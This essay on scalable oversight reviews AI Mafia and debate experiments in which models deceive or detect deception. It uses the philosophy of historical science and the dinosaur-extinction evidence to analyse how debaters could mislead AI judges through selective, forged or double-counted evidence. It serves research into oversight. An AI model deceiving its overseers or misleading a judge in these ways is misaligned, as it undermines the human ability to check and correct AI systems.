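In the party game Mafia, players use each other's behavior to work out who is lying. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had AI models play a version with five villagers and one Mafia player, whose role was hidden from the others. Each night the Mafia player eliminates a villager. Each day the survivors talk for three rounds and vote to eliminate a suspect. The villagers win if they vote out the Mafia player, who wins once only one villager is left.

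Nobody can check a player's role, so all the evidence is circumstantial: who accused whom, who voted for whom, and who died in the night. In one game, a villager named Emma described how she would behave if she were guilty, then asked Mary what she would do differently. Mary, the Mafia player, complained that any answer she gave would look suspicious.

Engels and colleagues counted a game as successful oversight if the villagers won. They paired up models from 2024 and early 2025, with one model playing the villagers and another the Mafia player, and used the results to give each model two ratings on the Elo scale used in chess. One rating, V, measures skill at detecting the liar, and the other, M, measures skill at being the liar. The villagers' chance of winning is then

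p = 1 / (1 + 10^((M − V)/400)).

The villagers have a 50% chance of winning when their rating equals the liar's, and a 9% chance when it is 400 points lower. The researchers compared these ratings with each model's general Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. More capable models were better at both detection and deception, but detection improved faster with capability. If villagers and liars improve together, the villagers should gradually gain the advantage.

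The estimates are much worse when the supervisor is weaker than the system it supervises. Engels and colleagues put the chance of successful oversight at 13.5% for a general gap of 400 points, and lower for wider gaps. This figure already allows for supervision in stages, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks the next, and every check has to succeed. It is an extrapolation, because the strongest and weakest models in the study were only 274 points apart.

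For debate, the same method gives an oversight success rate of 51.7%. Two models argued for three rounds before a judge who could not see any source article, and oversight succeeded if the judge picked the right answer. More capable models were better judges but were no harder to judge as debaters, at least on the main set of questions, which concerned common misconceptions. However, Engels and colleagues point out that a judge who guessed at random would succeed 50% of the time. This high baseline is the main reason debate looks almost four times as safe as Mafia.

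They add that random players almost never win the other games, which seems wrong for Mafia. If the group eliminated a surviving player at random each day, the villagers would win 38% of games that open with a day and 47% of those that open with a night. The estimate of 13.5% is far below either figure. The fitted lines may not hold for skill gaps that large. Or a much stronger liar may be able to mislead the villagers so badly that they would do better to ignore the discussion and choose at random. Debaters can similarly talk a judge out of a good starting guess.

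Mafia also gives honest players help that a debate about Hale's letter would not. Five of them start against one liar, and they can check the liar's later explanations against every vote and killing. A debater who lies about the letter only describes it, so the judge has no actions to check the description against.

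## How the historical sciences settle claims about facts nobody can observe

Geologists and palaeontologists can look for more evidence of past events, but they cannot observe or repeat events such as the opening of the Atlantic or the death of the last dinosaur. For that reason Henry Gee, an editor of the journal *Nature*, argued around the turn of the century that hypotheses about the distant past are unscientific. The philosopher Carol Cleland (2001), in *Historical science, experimental science, and the scientific method*, replied that researchers test such hypotheses in a different way, and that they have good reason, based on how nature works, to expect it to succeed.

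### The search for a smoking gun

On Cleland's account, researchers start from traces that puzzle them and propose several explanations that cannot all be true. They then look for a "smoking gun", her term for a new trace that one of these explains better than the others.

One of her examples is continental drift. In 1912 Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had moved apart, which explained why the coasts of Africa and South America fit together and why rocks and fossils match across the Atlantic. His opponents thought that the Earth's crust moved only up and down as the planet cooled and shrank. In the 1960s oceanographers found magnetic stripes on the sea floor, in the same order on both sides of the Mid-Atlantic Ridge. New rock preserves the direction of the Earth's magnetic field, which occasionally reverses, so sea floor that forms at the ridge and spreads both ways should have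 matching stripes. The theory that the crust moves only up and down gave no reason to expect them.

*Methodological and Epistemic Differences between Historical Science and Experimental Science* (Cleland, 2002) describes the limits of a smoking gun. It need not refute the rival explanations, and may have nothing to do with them. It also can only show which of the explanations proposed so far is best. If nobody has thought of the right one, the favored explanation is wrong, and a later discovery may lead scientists to replace it.

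### More traces than anyone needs

Cleland expects such traces to exist because an event usually leaves far more of them than anyone would need to infer that it happened. The idea comes from the philosopher David Lewis, who in 1979 called it the asymmetry of overdetermination. When a baseball breaks a window, a few pieces of glass are enough to show that the window broke. Someone who wanted to hide the accident would have to deal with every piece separately, whereas preventing it would have taken a single step, such as not hitting the ball.

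Cleland compares this to the difficulty of committing a perfect crime. A murderer has to remove footprints, fingerprints, flakes of skin and disturbed dust, and wiping away one footprint leaves the others. She attributes the asymmetry to physics. Broken things do not reassemble themselves, and waves spread outwards from their source, so a short stretch of ripples on a pond can show where a stone went in.

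Lewis held that, given the laws of nature, each of many small sets of traces is enough to establish that a past event happened. Cleland allows a weaker version, in which the traces only make the event very probable. The weaker version seems safer, since a vandal could scatter broken glass around an empty frame when no window had broken there.

Either way, the thesis concerns which traces exist, but a researcher needs traces that someone can find. If Ruth Orme burned Hale's letter near a window, some of the light from the fire is still travelling through space, more than 150 light years away. That light counts as a trace, but nobody will ever detect it. Cleland accepts that some traces are too small, distant or complicated for any human to decode. She still concludes that the chance of finding one that separates the rival hypotheses is "fairly high". Forber and Griffith (2011), in *Historical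 Reconstruction*, object that this doesn't follow, because the chance also depends on which traces survive, what instruments exist and how specific the question is.

The last of these matters a great deal for Hale's letter. Anything Orme did because she received the letter is a trace of it, but an action is a trace of its contents only if she would have acted differently had the letter said something else. Likewise, geologists can be sure that an asteroid struck without knowing what time of day it struck.

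### Why independent traces count for more

Suppose three medieval chronicles describe the same flood, and each description is four times as likely if the flood happened as if it did not. If the chroniclers worked independently, the likelihood ratios multiply to 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. Starting odds of 1 to 3 become 64 to 3, or a probability of about 96%. If two of the chroniclers copied the third, the three chronicles provide no more evidence than one, and the probability is about 57%.

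A historian therefore has to explain why the chronicles agree before counting them as separate evidence. Aviezer Tucker, in *Our Knowledge of the Past* (2004), treats historiography as an attempt to explain present evidence of past events. In his view, researchers first ask whether similar pieces of evidence have a common cause, and only then what that cause was. The common cause of the three descriptions might be the flood itself or an older book that all three writers had read.

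Forber and Griffith extend this to physical traces, where inferences can share a mistake even though nobody has copied anybody. To infer an event 66 million years ago from a layer of clay, a geologist has to make assumptions about how fast the clay formed, how well the instruments work and whether anything has disturbed the layer since. Forber and Griffith measure the independence of two inferences by how few of these assumptions they share. For example, if two inferences each depend on one assumption with a 20% chance of being wrong, both fail 20% of the time when they share the assumption, but only 4% of the time when their assumptions are different and unrelated.

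They also require the inferences to be sensitive, meaning that a different measurement would have given a clearly different answer. If two methods would have agreed whatever the rocks contained, their agreement provides no support. The nineteenth-century philosopher William Whewell called the convergence of separate lines of evidence consilience, and Forber and Griffith argue that it supports claims about the deep past better than any smoking gun. Someone who dislikes a conclusion drawn from a single trace can always blame a weak assumption behind it.

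Cleland (2011) says in *Prediction and Explanation in Historical Natural Science* that a smoking gun may consist of a large and varied body of evidence, which makes Cleland's account more like Forber and Griffith's. Forber and Griffith reply that calling many traces a smoking gun does not explain why they are stronger evidence together. Both sides can be right about different things, since researchers can use a discriminating trace to choose between hypotheses and the convergence of many traces to judge how far to trust the one they chose.

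### Coincidences that mean nothing

Striking similarities can have separate causes. Elliott Sober, a philosopher of biology, points out that bread prices in Britain and sea levels in Venice have both risen over the past two centuries for unrelated reasons. Birds, bats and insects all have wings, but they did not inherit them from a shared winged ancestor. Sober and Tucker therefore think researchers should stay neutral between common and separate causes until they know something about the particular case.

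Cleland thinks a common cause should be the default explanation. She replies that it is not much of a coincidence when two quantities both rise, since any quantity is likely to drift up or down for a while. But if bread prices and sea levels rose in exact proportion, scientists would look for a link, perhaps a warming climate that melted glaciers and damaged wheat. She admits that biology is different, because natural selection gives a reason to expect similar features to evolve separately.

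Even in geology, the default assumption of a single cause can mislead for a time. Palaeontologists once took the extinctions at the end of the Permian period, about 250 million years ago, for one long event and proposed single causes for it. Better fossils and dates then showed two collapses about 10 million years apart. Cleland counts this in favour of her account, because researchers gave up the single cause when the evidence contradicted it and then looked for a cause of each collapse. The case also shows that inferring one cause from traces that look simultaneous is only as reliable as their dating.

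### Thirty times too much iridium

The extinction at the end of the Cretaceous period, which killed every dinosaur except the birds, is the standard test of these ideas. Before 1980, palaeontologists took many explanations seriously, including disease, a changing climate, a nearby exploding star, volcanoes and a meteorite. According to Cleland, most suspected that nobody would ever know which was right.

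The physicist Luis Alvarez and his son Walter, a geologist, found the decisive clue while trying to work out how long a layer of clay had taken to form. The layer is about a centimetre thick and marks the end of the Cretaceous. They planned to estimate the time from the amount of iridium in the clay. This metal is rare in the Earth's crust because most of it sank while the planet was forming, but dust from meteorites adds a little at a steady rate, so a layer with more iridium should have taken longer to build up.

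Luis and Walter Alvarez, working with the chemists Frank Asaro and Helen Michel, measured 9.1 parts per billion of iridium in the Italian clay, against 0.3 in the nearby rock. At the usual rate at which cosmic dust falls, the layer would have taken more than a million years to form, which did not fit the dates of the rocks around it. Samples from Denmark and New Zealand had a similar excess of iridium.

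The team then considered other sources of iridium, each of which should have left a further trace:

- If the iridium had come out of seawater, the sea would have needed to contain much more of it than it does today, and the rock just above the clay should have had a shortage. It did not.
- An exploding star should have left plutonium-244 as well, and they found none. The proportions of the two forms of iridium also matched those typical of the solar system to within one percent.

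Within two years, researchers had reported the excess iridium at nearly 40 sites around the world. A local accident, such as water concentrating the metal in one valley, was now an unlikely explanation because similar accidents would have had to happen independently at many sites. Only an impact or volcanoes still seemed able to explain so much iridium. Eruptions bring up material from deep inside the Earth, where iridium is more common. At about the right time, lava had flooded at least a million square kilometres of India, forming the Deccan Traps.

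### What an eruption could not explain

In 1984 Bruce Bohor and colleagues reported that quartz grains from the boundary clay had a cross-hatched pattern of fractures. Quartz of this kind, called shocked quartz, forms only at pressures above 8.5 gigapascals, about 84,000 times air pressure at sea level. At the time, scientists knew of it only in meteorite craters and at the sites of nuclear explosions. Some volcanologists suggested that violent eruptions might also produce it, but fieldwork did not support this.

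Other unusual materials from the same layer fitted an impact better than an eruption. Researchers found microscopic diamonds that contained almost none of the nitrogen present in diamonds from the Earth's mantle and were so small that the heat of an eruption would probably have destroyed them. They also found nickel-rich crystals like those that form when a meteorite melts in the atmosphere. Cleland remarks that even without the iridium, these traces would have given scientists excellent grounds to believe in the impact. In her view, the iridium and the shocked quartz had convinced most geologists before anyone found a crater.

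### The crater, its size and its date

In 1991 Alan Hildebrand and colleagues announced that they had identified the crater, buried under younger rock near the Mexican village of Puerto Chicxulub. Detailed gravity measurements put its diameter at 175 to 180 kilometres.

The Chicxulub crater gave researchers another way to estimate the size of the asteroid. The Alvarez team had used the amount of iridium worldwide and its usual concentration in meteorites to estimate a diameter between 6.6 and 14 kilometres. A second estimate, which treated the clay itself as fallen debris, gave 7.5 kilometres. A crater is about twenty times as wide as the object that makes it, so Chicxulub implies roughly 9 kilometres. Both earlier estimates relied on an assumption about how much debris had stayed in the upper atmosphere. Forber and Griffith value the crater estimate because it does not use that assumption.

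However, this agreement is easier to reach than it looks, because an object's mass grows with the cube of its diameter. The range from 6.6 to 14 kilometres covers a nearly tenfold difference in mass, so a large error in the iridium measurement would change the estimated diameter only modestly.

The dates are a stricter test. In 1992 Carl Swisher and colleagues dated the crater to 64.98 ± 0.05 million years ago and glassy droplets from the boundary layer to 65.01 ± 0.08 million. An unrelated crater that was equally likely to have formed at any time in the past 100 million years would have a 1 in 500 chance of falling within 100,000 years of the boundary. The melted rock in the crater also had the same chemical signature as the droplets.

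Both dates came from the decay of radioactive potassium into argon, so an error in calibrating that method would shift both. Geologists have recalibrated it, and *Deccan Volcanism And Mass Extinction* (2026) dates the impact to 66.05 million years ago. The revision shifted the dates of the boundary and the crater together, so the conclusion that they are the same age still held, even though the original age was wrong by about a million years.

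Cleland denies that the crater was pivotal. She argues that shocked quartz all over the world suggests a worldwide catastrophe, which a crater in Mexico does not by itself imply. She adds that failing to find a crater would have surprised nobody, since most of the planet is ocean and the sea floor is constantly renewed. By Forber and Griffith's figures, the chance that the crater would be gone is about one in six, which is lower than she suggests. About two thirds of the Earth's surface was oceanic crust at the time, and nearly a quarter of that crust has since sunk back into the mantle. Still, an unsuccessful search would have been weak evidence against an impact.

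The crater did help with the narrower question of whether one object struck or several. Until 1991 the evidence could not rule out several smaller objects striking at about the same time. The crater matched the boundary layer in both size and date, which made a single large impact much more likely.

### Whether the impact caused the extinction

Proof that an asteroid had struck did not establish that it killed the dinosaurs. In the early 1980s, researchers could not tell from the fossil record whether extinctions had happened a few years apart or over 10,000 to 500,000 years, and some groups seemed to have been declining well before the impact.

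More detailed fossil studies strengthened the case. Peter Ward traced ammonites, shelled relatives of squid, up to the boundary, where they vanish. Kirk Johnson and Leo Hickey found plentiful pollen from flowering plants below the clay and plentiful fern spores above it. Ferns are among the first plants to colonise devastated ground, as botanists saw after the eruption of Mount St Helens. Foraminifera, which are single-celled sea creatures, also become almost undetectable within millimetres of the iridium.

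Dinosaurs are a harder case because their fossils are rare. In 1982 Philip Signor and Jere Lipps showed that rare species will seem to disappear early even if everything died on the same day, because the last fossil anyone finds is unlikely to come from the last animal that lived. Forber and Griffith, adapting a framework of Sober's, work out how much a missing fossil should count. Suppose a search of the rock from shortly before the impact turns up no trace of a species. Let *a* be the chance of finding a fossil from that time if the species was still alive, and *q* the chance that it was still alive if extinctions were gradual. If a catastrophe killed it later, it was certainly alive. The likelihood ratio in favour of gradual extinction is then

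(1 − qa) / (1 − a).

For a dinosaur, *a* might be 10%. With *q* at 50%, the ratio is about 1.06, so a missing dinosaur is almost no evidence for a gradual decline. For a common kind of pollen, *a* might be 99%, and the ratio would be about 50. Missing pollen would have been strong evidence for a gradual decline, but researchers found the pollen.

Each species found just below the clay favours the catastrophe by a ratio of 1/*q*, or 2 with these numbers. One species is weak evidence, but if ten species all last until the boundary, and each would have had an independent even chance of dying out earlier under gradual extinction, the combined ratio is about 1,000.

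Forber and Griffith therefore accept that the impact caused some of the extinctions, but in 2011 they thought there was little support for the claim that it caused nearly all of them. They saw a risk of circular reasoning, because defenders of that claim used the impact to date the disappearance of rare species, then cited the sudden disappearance of so many species as evidence that the impact had killed them. Existing models were also too vague to predict which species an impact should kill, so the survival of crocodiles and birds and the extinction of non-avian dinosaurs did not count for or against the hypothesis.

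| Trace | If an asteroid struck | If eruptions were responsible | What it helped to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess iridium worldwide | Expected | Seemed possible at first | Left impact and eruptions as the main candidates |
| No plutonium-244 | Expected | Expected | Counted against an exploding star |
| Shocked quartz | Expected | No known volcanic source | Favoured an impact |
| Lava of about the right age | Could be a coincidence | Expected | Showed that eruptions were a serious rival |
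| Dinosaur fossils thinning out early | Expected, because they are rare | Expected | Very little |
| Pollen and plankton vanishing at the clay | Expected | Hard to explain by slow eruptions | Linked the impact to some extinctions |

### What part the volcanoes played

Science News' *Dueling dates for a huge eruption reignite the debate over dinosaurs’ death* reports that the end-Cretaceous extinction is the only known mass extinction that coincides with both a giant impact and a giant series of eruptions. So the rough timing fits both explanations. In 2019, two teams using different methods published more precise dates for the Deccan lava. They agreed that the eruptions began about 400,000 years before the impact and ended about 600,000 years after the end of the Cretaceous, according to National Geographic.

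Lava that erupted after the impact cannot have caused the extinction, so the share that erupted before it matters. The team that used argon dating estimated that about 75% of the lava erupted after the impact, whereas earlier work had put that figure at only 20%, according to Space.com's *What Really Killed the Dinosaurs?* The new estimate cuts the share that could have contributed to the extinction from four fifths to about a quarter. The article also describes a hypothesis that the impact triggered new lava flows, in which case the two proposed causes would not be independent.

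Sharma, Adatte and colleagues argue in *Paleoenvironmental implications of Deccan volcanism relative to the Cretaceous-Paleogene (K-Pg) mass extinction* that the volcanoes played a role in the extinction. They cite dates from the decay of uranium into lead, which put the start of the most intense eruptions about 250,000 years before the boundary, and take this to suggest a causal link. But they would still need to explain why so much pollen and plankton disappears exactly at the clay layer.

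Volcanoes would have done most of their damage through gases that changed the climate, so traces of the past climate can directly test their role in the extinction. Pincelli Hull and colleagues found in 2020 that a number of species moved towards the poles but moved back well before the impact. ScienceBlog reported Hull's answer to whether the volcanoes mattered as "No, they didn't". Climate scientists from Utrecht and Manchester found that the eruptions caused a temporary cold period, whose effects had worn off thousands of years before the impact, according to Utrecht University's *Massive volcanic eruptions did not cause the extinction of dinosaurs*. Megan Sever reported in Science News on a modelling study that also attributed the extinction to the impact and suggested that the volcanoes may even have helped life.

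These studies use different kinds of evidence and agree that the eruptions were not the main cause. A smaller contribution is harder to exclude, because some populations can remain small after the climate recovers, and rare animals leave too few fossils to show whether this happened to them.

### Traces that are gone for good

The extinction left traces all over the planet, so it may be an unusually favourable case. Derek Turner, a philosopher of science, argues that natural processes destroy so much information about the past that overdetermination gives little reason for confidence. The past may have had an enormous number of effects, but those that remain may not be enough to decide between two serious hypotheses. In *Making Prehistory* (2007), he gave the colours of dinosaurs as an example of something palaeontologists would never discover.

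He was soon proved wrong about the example. In 2008 Jakob Vinther and colleagues identified grains of the pigment melanin in a fossil bird feather from the Cretaceous, and in 2010 two teams reported colour patterns for small feathered dinosaurs. Cleland takes this as a warning against declaring any question about the past unanswerable. She distinguishes processes that destroy information from those that only degrade it, and she expects better instruments to recover much of what looks lost.

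One bad example does not refute Turner's general claim, though. The new method needs exceptionally well-preserved feathers, and many dinosaurs left none. People also hear more about questions scientists have solved than about those they gave up on. Cleland thinks the chance of success is fairly high and Forber and Griffith think it is rather low, but neither estimate comes from counting the questions researchers have tried to answer.

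Sober's work on evolution shows why the line between degraded and destroyed can be hard to draw. DNA has only four letters, so two sequences that have changed at random for long enough will match at about 25% of positions even if they began as identical copies. In the simplest model, where every change of letter is equally likely, the share that still matches is

¼ + ¾ e^(−4d/3),

where *d* is the average number of changes per position separating the two copies. After one change per position, 45% of the letters match. After three, the figure is 26.4%, and after five it is 25.1%. The match never quite falls to chance, so in principle some information always survives. But distinguishing 26.4% from 25% takes a sequence of about 4,000 letters, and distinguishing 25.1% from 25% takes about 800,000. If the two copies are only a few thousand letters long, the information has gone for every practical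 purpose, and no better instrument will bring it back. Sober and Mike Steel have calculated upper limits of this kind on how much a set of data can reveal about evolutionary history.

Natural selection erases some information. If it drives every population towards the same body size, for example, their present size no longer shows how big their ancestors were. But selection may still leave marks in the DNA near the genes it acted on, so a question that can't be answered from one kind of trace may be answerable from another.

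### Learning about one past event from another

The philosopher Adrian Currie thinks this debate concentrates too much on traces. In *Rock, Bone, and Ruin* (2018) he argues that researchers succeed by using whatever is available, including models, experiments, living animals that resemble extinct ones, and links between different facts about the past. For instance, if sauropods, the giant long-necked dinosaurs, were hot-blooded, they must have eaten enormous amounts to fuel their bodies. Evidence about their metabolism is then also evidence about how much they ate, even if no remains of their food survive.

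Researchers can learn more by inferring one unobserved fact from another, but uncertainty about the first carries over to the second. If there is an 80% chance that sauropods were hot-blooded, and a 95% chance that they ate heavily if they were, then the chance that they ate heavily is at least 76%. An argument with several such steps would soon become weak unless other evidence supported the later ones.

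Currie is also optimistic because answering one question often makes another answerable, and few people can predict which discoveries will matter. The Alvarez team, for example, set out to measure how fast some clay had formed. This unpredictability is a good reason not to abandon a question too early, but it applies best where researchers can keep looking in new places. Turner (2013), in *Historical geology*, agrees with Cleland about much of the field but points out that important kinds of historical research do not involve a search for a smoking gun.

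### How life began

The origin of life remains unsettled, largely because we lack traces of it, but biologists have strong evidence that all living things descend from one ancestor. All known organisms build their proteins mainly from the same 20 or so amino acids, out of more than a hundred found in nature. They also use essentially the same genetic code, although others are chemically possible. Shared ancestry explains these similarities far better than coincidence does.

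That ancestor already had genes, proteins and the complicated machinery that translates genes into proteins, so it was not the first living thing. Cleland notes that scientists have not found compelling traces of anything earlier in the chemistry of living microbes or in ancient rocks. Carbon in grains of rock 3.8 billion years old suggests that life existed by then, but does not show how that life worked or where it started.

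Experiments on the origin of life have shown what could have happened. In 1953 Stanley Miller passed electrical discharges through methane, hydrogen, ammonia and water, and produced amino acids. Many people took this as support for the idea that life began in a "primordial soup". Chemists have since found that amino acids form under many conditions, so Miller's result gives little reason to prefer a soup to a volcanic vent on the sea floor. Researchers still have many rival hypotheses, and they have found no trace of the event that favours one over the others.

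Life that began separately on another planet would give scientists something to compare with life on Earth. In 1996, a team at the Johnson Space Center thought they might have found evidence of it in a Martian meteorite discovered in Antarctica. The meteorite contained tiny crystals of the mineral magnetite. About a quarter of them had a shape and purity that, as far as anyone then knew, only bacteria could produce, and the team called them a smoking gun. Other scientists wanted to rule out a chemical origin first. Some features of the rock suggested temperatures above 650°C, too hot for life as we know it, while others suggested it had stayed cooler.

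Cleland observes that if microbes had lived in the rock, we would expect to find other traces that are equally hard to explain without them. When she wrote, researchers had found none despite years of work with sophisticated equipment. This is some evidence against microbes, but the meteorite weighed only 1.9 kilograms, so there was little rock to search.

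## Whether competing debaters would bring out converging evidence

Geologists accepted the asteroid impact because many kinds of evidence, gathered by many teams, agreed. A debate judge gets evidence from only two debaters, each of whom will choose evidence that supports their side. Cleland expects past events to leave more traces than anyone needs to infer them, but this helps the judge only if the debaters present enough of those traces and the judge can tell which are genuine and how strong each is as evidence.

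### Ten traces of one letter

Suppose Hale's letter did call off the sale and ten independent traces of it survive, including the diary, the ledger and an innkeeper's account book. Each trace had a 70% chance of supporting the true answer and a 30% chance of supporting the false one, so each has a likelihood ratio of 7/3. As it turns out, seven support "yes" and three support "no". If the judge starts with even odds and sees all ten, the odds in favour of "yes" are

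(7/3)⁷ × (3/7)³ = (7/3)⁴ ≈ 30 to 1.

A consultant arguing for "no" would show only the three traces that support it. A judge who took those three for the whole record would think "no" was 13 times as likely as "yes". In a debate, Alice has a strong incentive to produce the other seven. If both debaters continue until they have no more traces to show, the judge sees seven for "yes" and three for "no" and concludes that "yes" is 30 times as likely, even though neither debater wanted to show the whole record.

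If each debater may show only three traces, the judge would see three against three, and have to guess, whenever both sides have at least three. With ten traces of this kind, that happens in 62% of disputes. Under the three-trace limit, the judge is right 69% of the time on average, about as often as a judge who reads one trace picked at random. A judge who sees all ten is right 90% of the time.

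Alice's advantage therefore depends on several conditions:

- The traces have to favour the truth. In about 5% of such disputes, more of them support the false answer by chance, and showing everything then misleads the judge.
- Someone has to be able to authenticate them. If Bob can forge four more, the judge sees seven against seven.
- The debaters need room to present them all, or a rule that makes up for the lack of room.
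- Someone has to expose any dependence between them. If four of Alice's seven traces come from one source and are worth only as much as one, she really has four against three, and the odds fall to about 2.3 to 1.
- The judge has to know roughly how much each trace is worth. If Bob convinces the judge that one of his traces has a likelihood ratio of 69 instead of 7/3, the odds fall back to even.

Competition gives the debaters a reason to bring out traces and expose dependence. But it doesn't make the traces favour the truth, and it can't authenticate a record or show the judge how much weight to give it.

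### Making do with fewer traces

Glazer and Rubinstein (2000), in *Debates and Decisions*, ask how a judge should rule without time to hear everything. In their model, each of five equally important facts supports one of two answers, which gives 32 possible combinations, and the right verdict is the answer that most of the facts support. Both debaters know all five facts and cannot lie about them, but the judge has time to hear only two.

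The judge's accuracy depends on the rule. Suppose only Alice speaks, and she wins if she can cite any two facts in her favour. She wins wrongly in the ten combinations where exactly two facts support her. The judge can cut these mistakes to four by sorting the facts beforehand into a group of three and a group of two. Alice must then cite two facts from the same group. If three or more facts support her, at least two must be in the same group, so she never loses wrongly. If only two support her, they will often be in different groups, and she loses as she should. Under the best rule that lets Bob reply to Alice, the judge makes three mistakes.

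Another kind of rule always gives the correct verdict. Alice lists three facts that she says support her, and Bob wins if he can prove that one of them supports him. With the ten traces, Alice would name six, and because she has seven, Bob could not refute her. If she had only three, any six she named would include at least three of Bob's, and he could win by showing the judge one of them. This is close to Irving and colleagues' idea of letting one debater summarise many lines of evidence and the other challenge any item. The rule needs two debaters who know all the traces and a judge who can see which side a trace supports.

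A judge can also learn from the evidence a debater doesn't cite. Glazer and Rubinstein asked students to imagine arguing that education had improved in most capital cities, after an opponent had shown that it had got worse in Bangkok. They could reply by citing one of Manila, Mexico City, Cairo and Brussels. Half chose Manila, though its closeness to Bangkok is irrelevant to the question. Glazer and Rubinstein suggest that listeners would take any other reply as an admission that education had got worse in Manila too. If Alice cites the bank's ledger and Bob replies with the innkeeper's accounts, the judge can fairly infer that the bank's other books don't help Bob, but only if he has seen them.

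### When several traces share a source

Four of Alice's traces might be the diary, the bank's ledger, a letter to Orme's sister and an entry in her solicitor's daybook. All four depend on what Orme thought Hale had written, so they are all misleading if she misread him. Bob has a strong reason to point this out because it lowers the odds against him, whereas a consultant arguing for "yes" would have none.

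Bob may also exaggerate the dependence, since traces that share a source are often only partly redundant. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, cite a standard formula for measurements with normally distributed errors. If the errors of *k* sources have correlation ρ, together they are worth

k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent sources. Four sources are worth four if ρ is 0, 1.6 if it is 0.5 and only one if it is 1. The formula is only a rough guide for records like Orme's, but with ρ at 0.5 it would put the odds at about 4 to 1. Alice will argue for a low ρ and Bob for a high one.

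People often don't allow for shared sources unless someone simplifies the problem. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, scored participants on a scale where 0 means allowing fully for the correlation between signals and 1 means ignoring it. The median was 0.68, and higher stakes barely changed it. In a simpler version of the task, the median was zero. This is mildly encouraging for debate, because an opponent can simplify the problem by pointing out that four records all come from Orme.

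Some AI judges ignore a warning that several reports share one source. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, showed four models false claims about invented people, backed by reports from invented news outlets. When the judge saw three identical reports instead of one, the share of false claims it accepted rose from 6% to 71% for Llama 3.2 and from 21% to 90% for phi4, both small models. A note explaining that all three reports reprinted one wire story made no significant difference to either model. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 76% of the claims without the note and none with it. The experimenters' note was true, but in a debate the warning would come from Bob, who would want the judge to believe it even if it were false.

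A judge can also recognise a shared source and then fail to act on it. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, gave GPT-5.5 reports of medical trials. When they asked which of two new reports came from a different trial, it was right every time. When they separately asked it to weigh the evidence for a treatment, it counted a second report from the same trial as independent confirmation in all five attempts for each of three treatments. In two later cases, the error fell from four attempts in five to none when they told the model to combine the evidence trial by trial. Bob should therefore point out a shared source and explain what follows from it.

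Newer models are not reliably more sensitive to independence. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) measured how much the independence of reports changed the final choices of 13 models. The effect was 70 percentage points for GPT-5.4 but less than one point for GPT-6 Sol, which relied almost entirely on each source's past accuracy. Bob's objection could therefore decide the verdict with one judge and hardly affect it with another. These disputes had no right answer, so the result doesn't show that either model judged badly.

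If a trainer told judges to count each source once, the judges would discard good evidence whenever the dependence is only partial. Shao and colleagues tested this instruction on problems that stated exactly how dependent the reports were. When reports from the same source had independent errors, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost perfect answers without the instruction. When given the instruction, they followed it and became less accurate. Strong judges can evidently do the arithmetic once they know the degree of dependence, but in a debate, the two sides may disagree about what it is.

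### Records that someone may have forged

If both debaters can forge traces freely, each can match every trace the other presents, whatever the letter said, and the equal-value proof applies again. The asteroid researchers hardly had to worry about forgery, since a forger would have had to plant iridium at dozens of sites around the world, but an innkeeper's account book is much easier to fake.

The archivist doesn't need to authenticate every record. Suppose Bob adds four forgeries to his three genuine traces, the archivist has time to examine one of the seven, and Bob loses the debate if that one is forged. If the archivist chooses at random, he catches Bob 57% of the time. If Alice knows which records are false and chooses for him, he catches Bob every time. But Alice may not know, because she didn't write the innkeeper's accounts and may never have seen them before.

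AI judges can be too trusting when evidence isn't authenticated. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a claimed source changes how much weight models give evidence, even when nothing in the transcript confirms that the source is real. In Metales and colleagues' experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 93% of the false claims after a single invented report. All four models tested accepted true and false claims about invented people at nearly the same rates, because they had little information besides the reports.

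### Who decides what a trace is worth

The ten-trace example assumes that every trace has a likelihood ratio of 7/3, but a real judge has to estimate the ratio. Everyday experience is enough to do that for a wet sidewalk, but in an unfamiliar field the judge has to rely on the debaters. A judge who had never heard of shocked quartz would not know whether eruptions produce it, and the volcanologists who suggested that they might would have sounded reasonable. A claim about relevance can therefore be as hard to check as the fact in dispute, even when the trace itself has been presented.

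Geologists can often check such claims because the laws of physics have not changed. For example, Forber and Griffith note that the rule relating a crater's width to the asteroid's size comes from experiments and computer simulations. This may be one reason to direct judges towards physical evidence. Judges who cited physical evidence in Liu and colleagues' study had a better record, but that is only weak support for doing so.

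No physical law connects Hale's letter to a cancelled loan, so the nearest substitute is a base rate from similar cases where someone can check the answer. Suppose the bank's books cover 40 failed sales for which the seller's letters survive. The seller withdrew in 20 of them, and 12 of those buyers cancelled their loans within days. In the other 20, the seller did not withdraw, and 3 buyers cancelled as quickly. Quick cancellations were four times as common when the seller withdrew, so the estimated likelihood ratio is 4, but with so few sales the true ratio could plausibly be from 1.3 to 12. With 400 sales in the same proportions, the range would narrow to 2.8 to 5.7.

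It therefore takes much less data on base rates to tell which answer a trace supports than to tell how strongly it does so. Knowing which answer each trace supports is enough for a rule like the one in which Alice names six traces, as long as the traces are about equally strong, but not if the verdict depends on an exact figure. At the starting odds of 1 to 3 used earlier, the ledger makes "yes" more likely than "no" only if its ratio is above 3, and even 400 sales would not quite be enough to establish that.

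The surviving cases may also be unrepresentative. If angry buyers tend to burn letters that call off a sale, the letters that can be matched with the bank's books will mostly belong to calmer buyers, who may have cancelled their loans less quickly. The debaters will also disagree about which cases are similar. Alice might compare Orme with every buyer in the county, while Bob compares him with buyers who were short of money, and both counts could be accurate. Holland and colleagues note more generally that a protocol can ensure that every report is accurate without controlling what else a debater conveys with it.

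### Predictions made before anyone looks

Scientists can limit this kind of selection by committing to their plans in advance. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) recommends that researchers publish their hypotheses, methods and planned analysis before collecting data. Running one more variation with AI agents is so easy that researchers can drift into searching for a result they like, without anyone else seeing the search. An AI debater could just as easily try hundreds of comparison groups. A protocol could require both debaters to agree on the group before either counts anything.

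Rival scientists also look for traces that no one has seen yet. The impact hypothesis predicted that other signs of an impact would appear in the boundary clay and nowhere else nearby. Forber and Griffith report that researchers then found osmium, gold and platinum there in the proportions typical of meteorites. Liu and colleagues' debaters could not search for new evidence in this way because their pool of facts was fixed.

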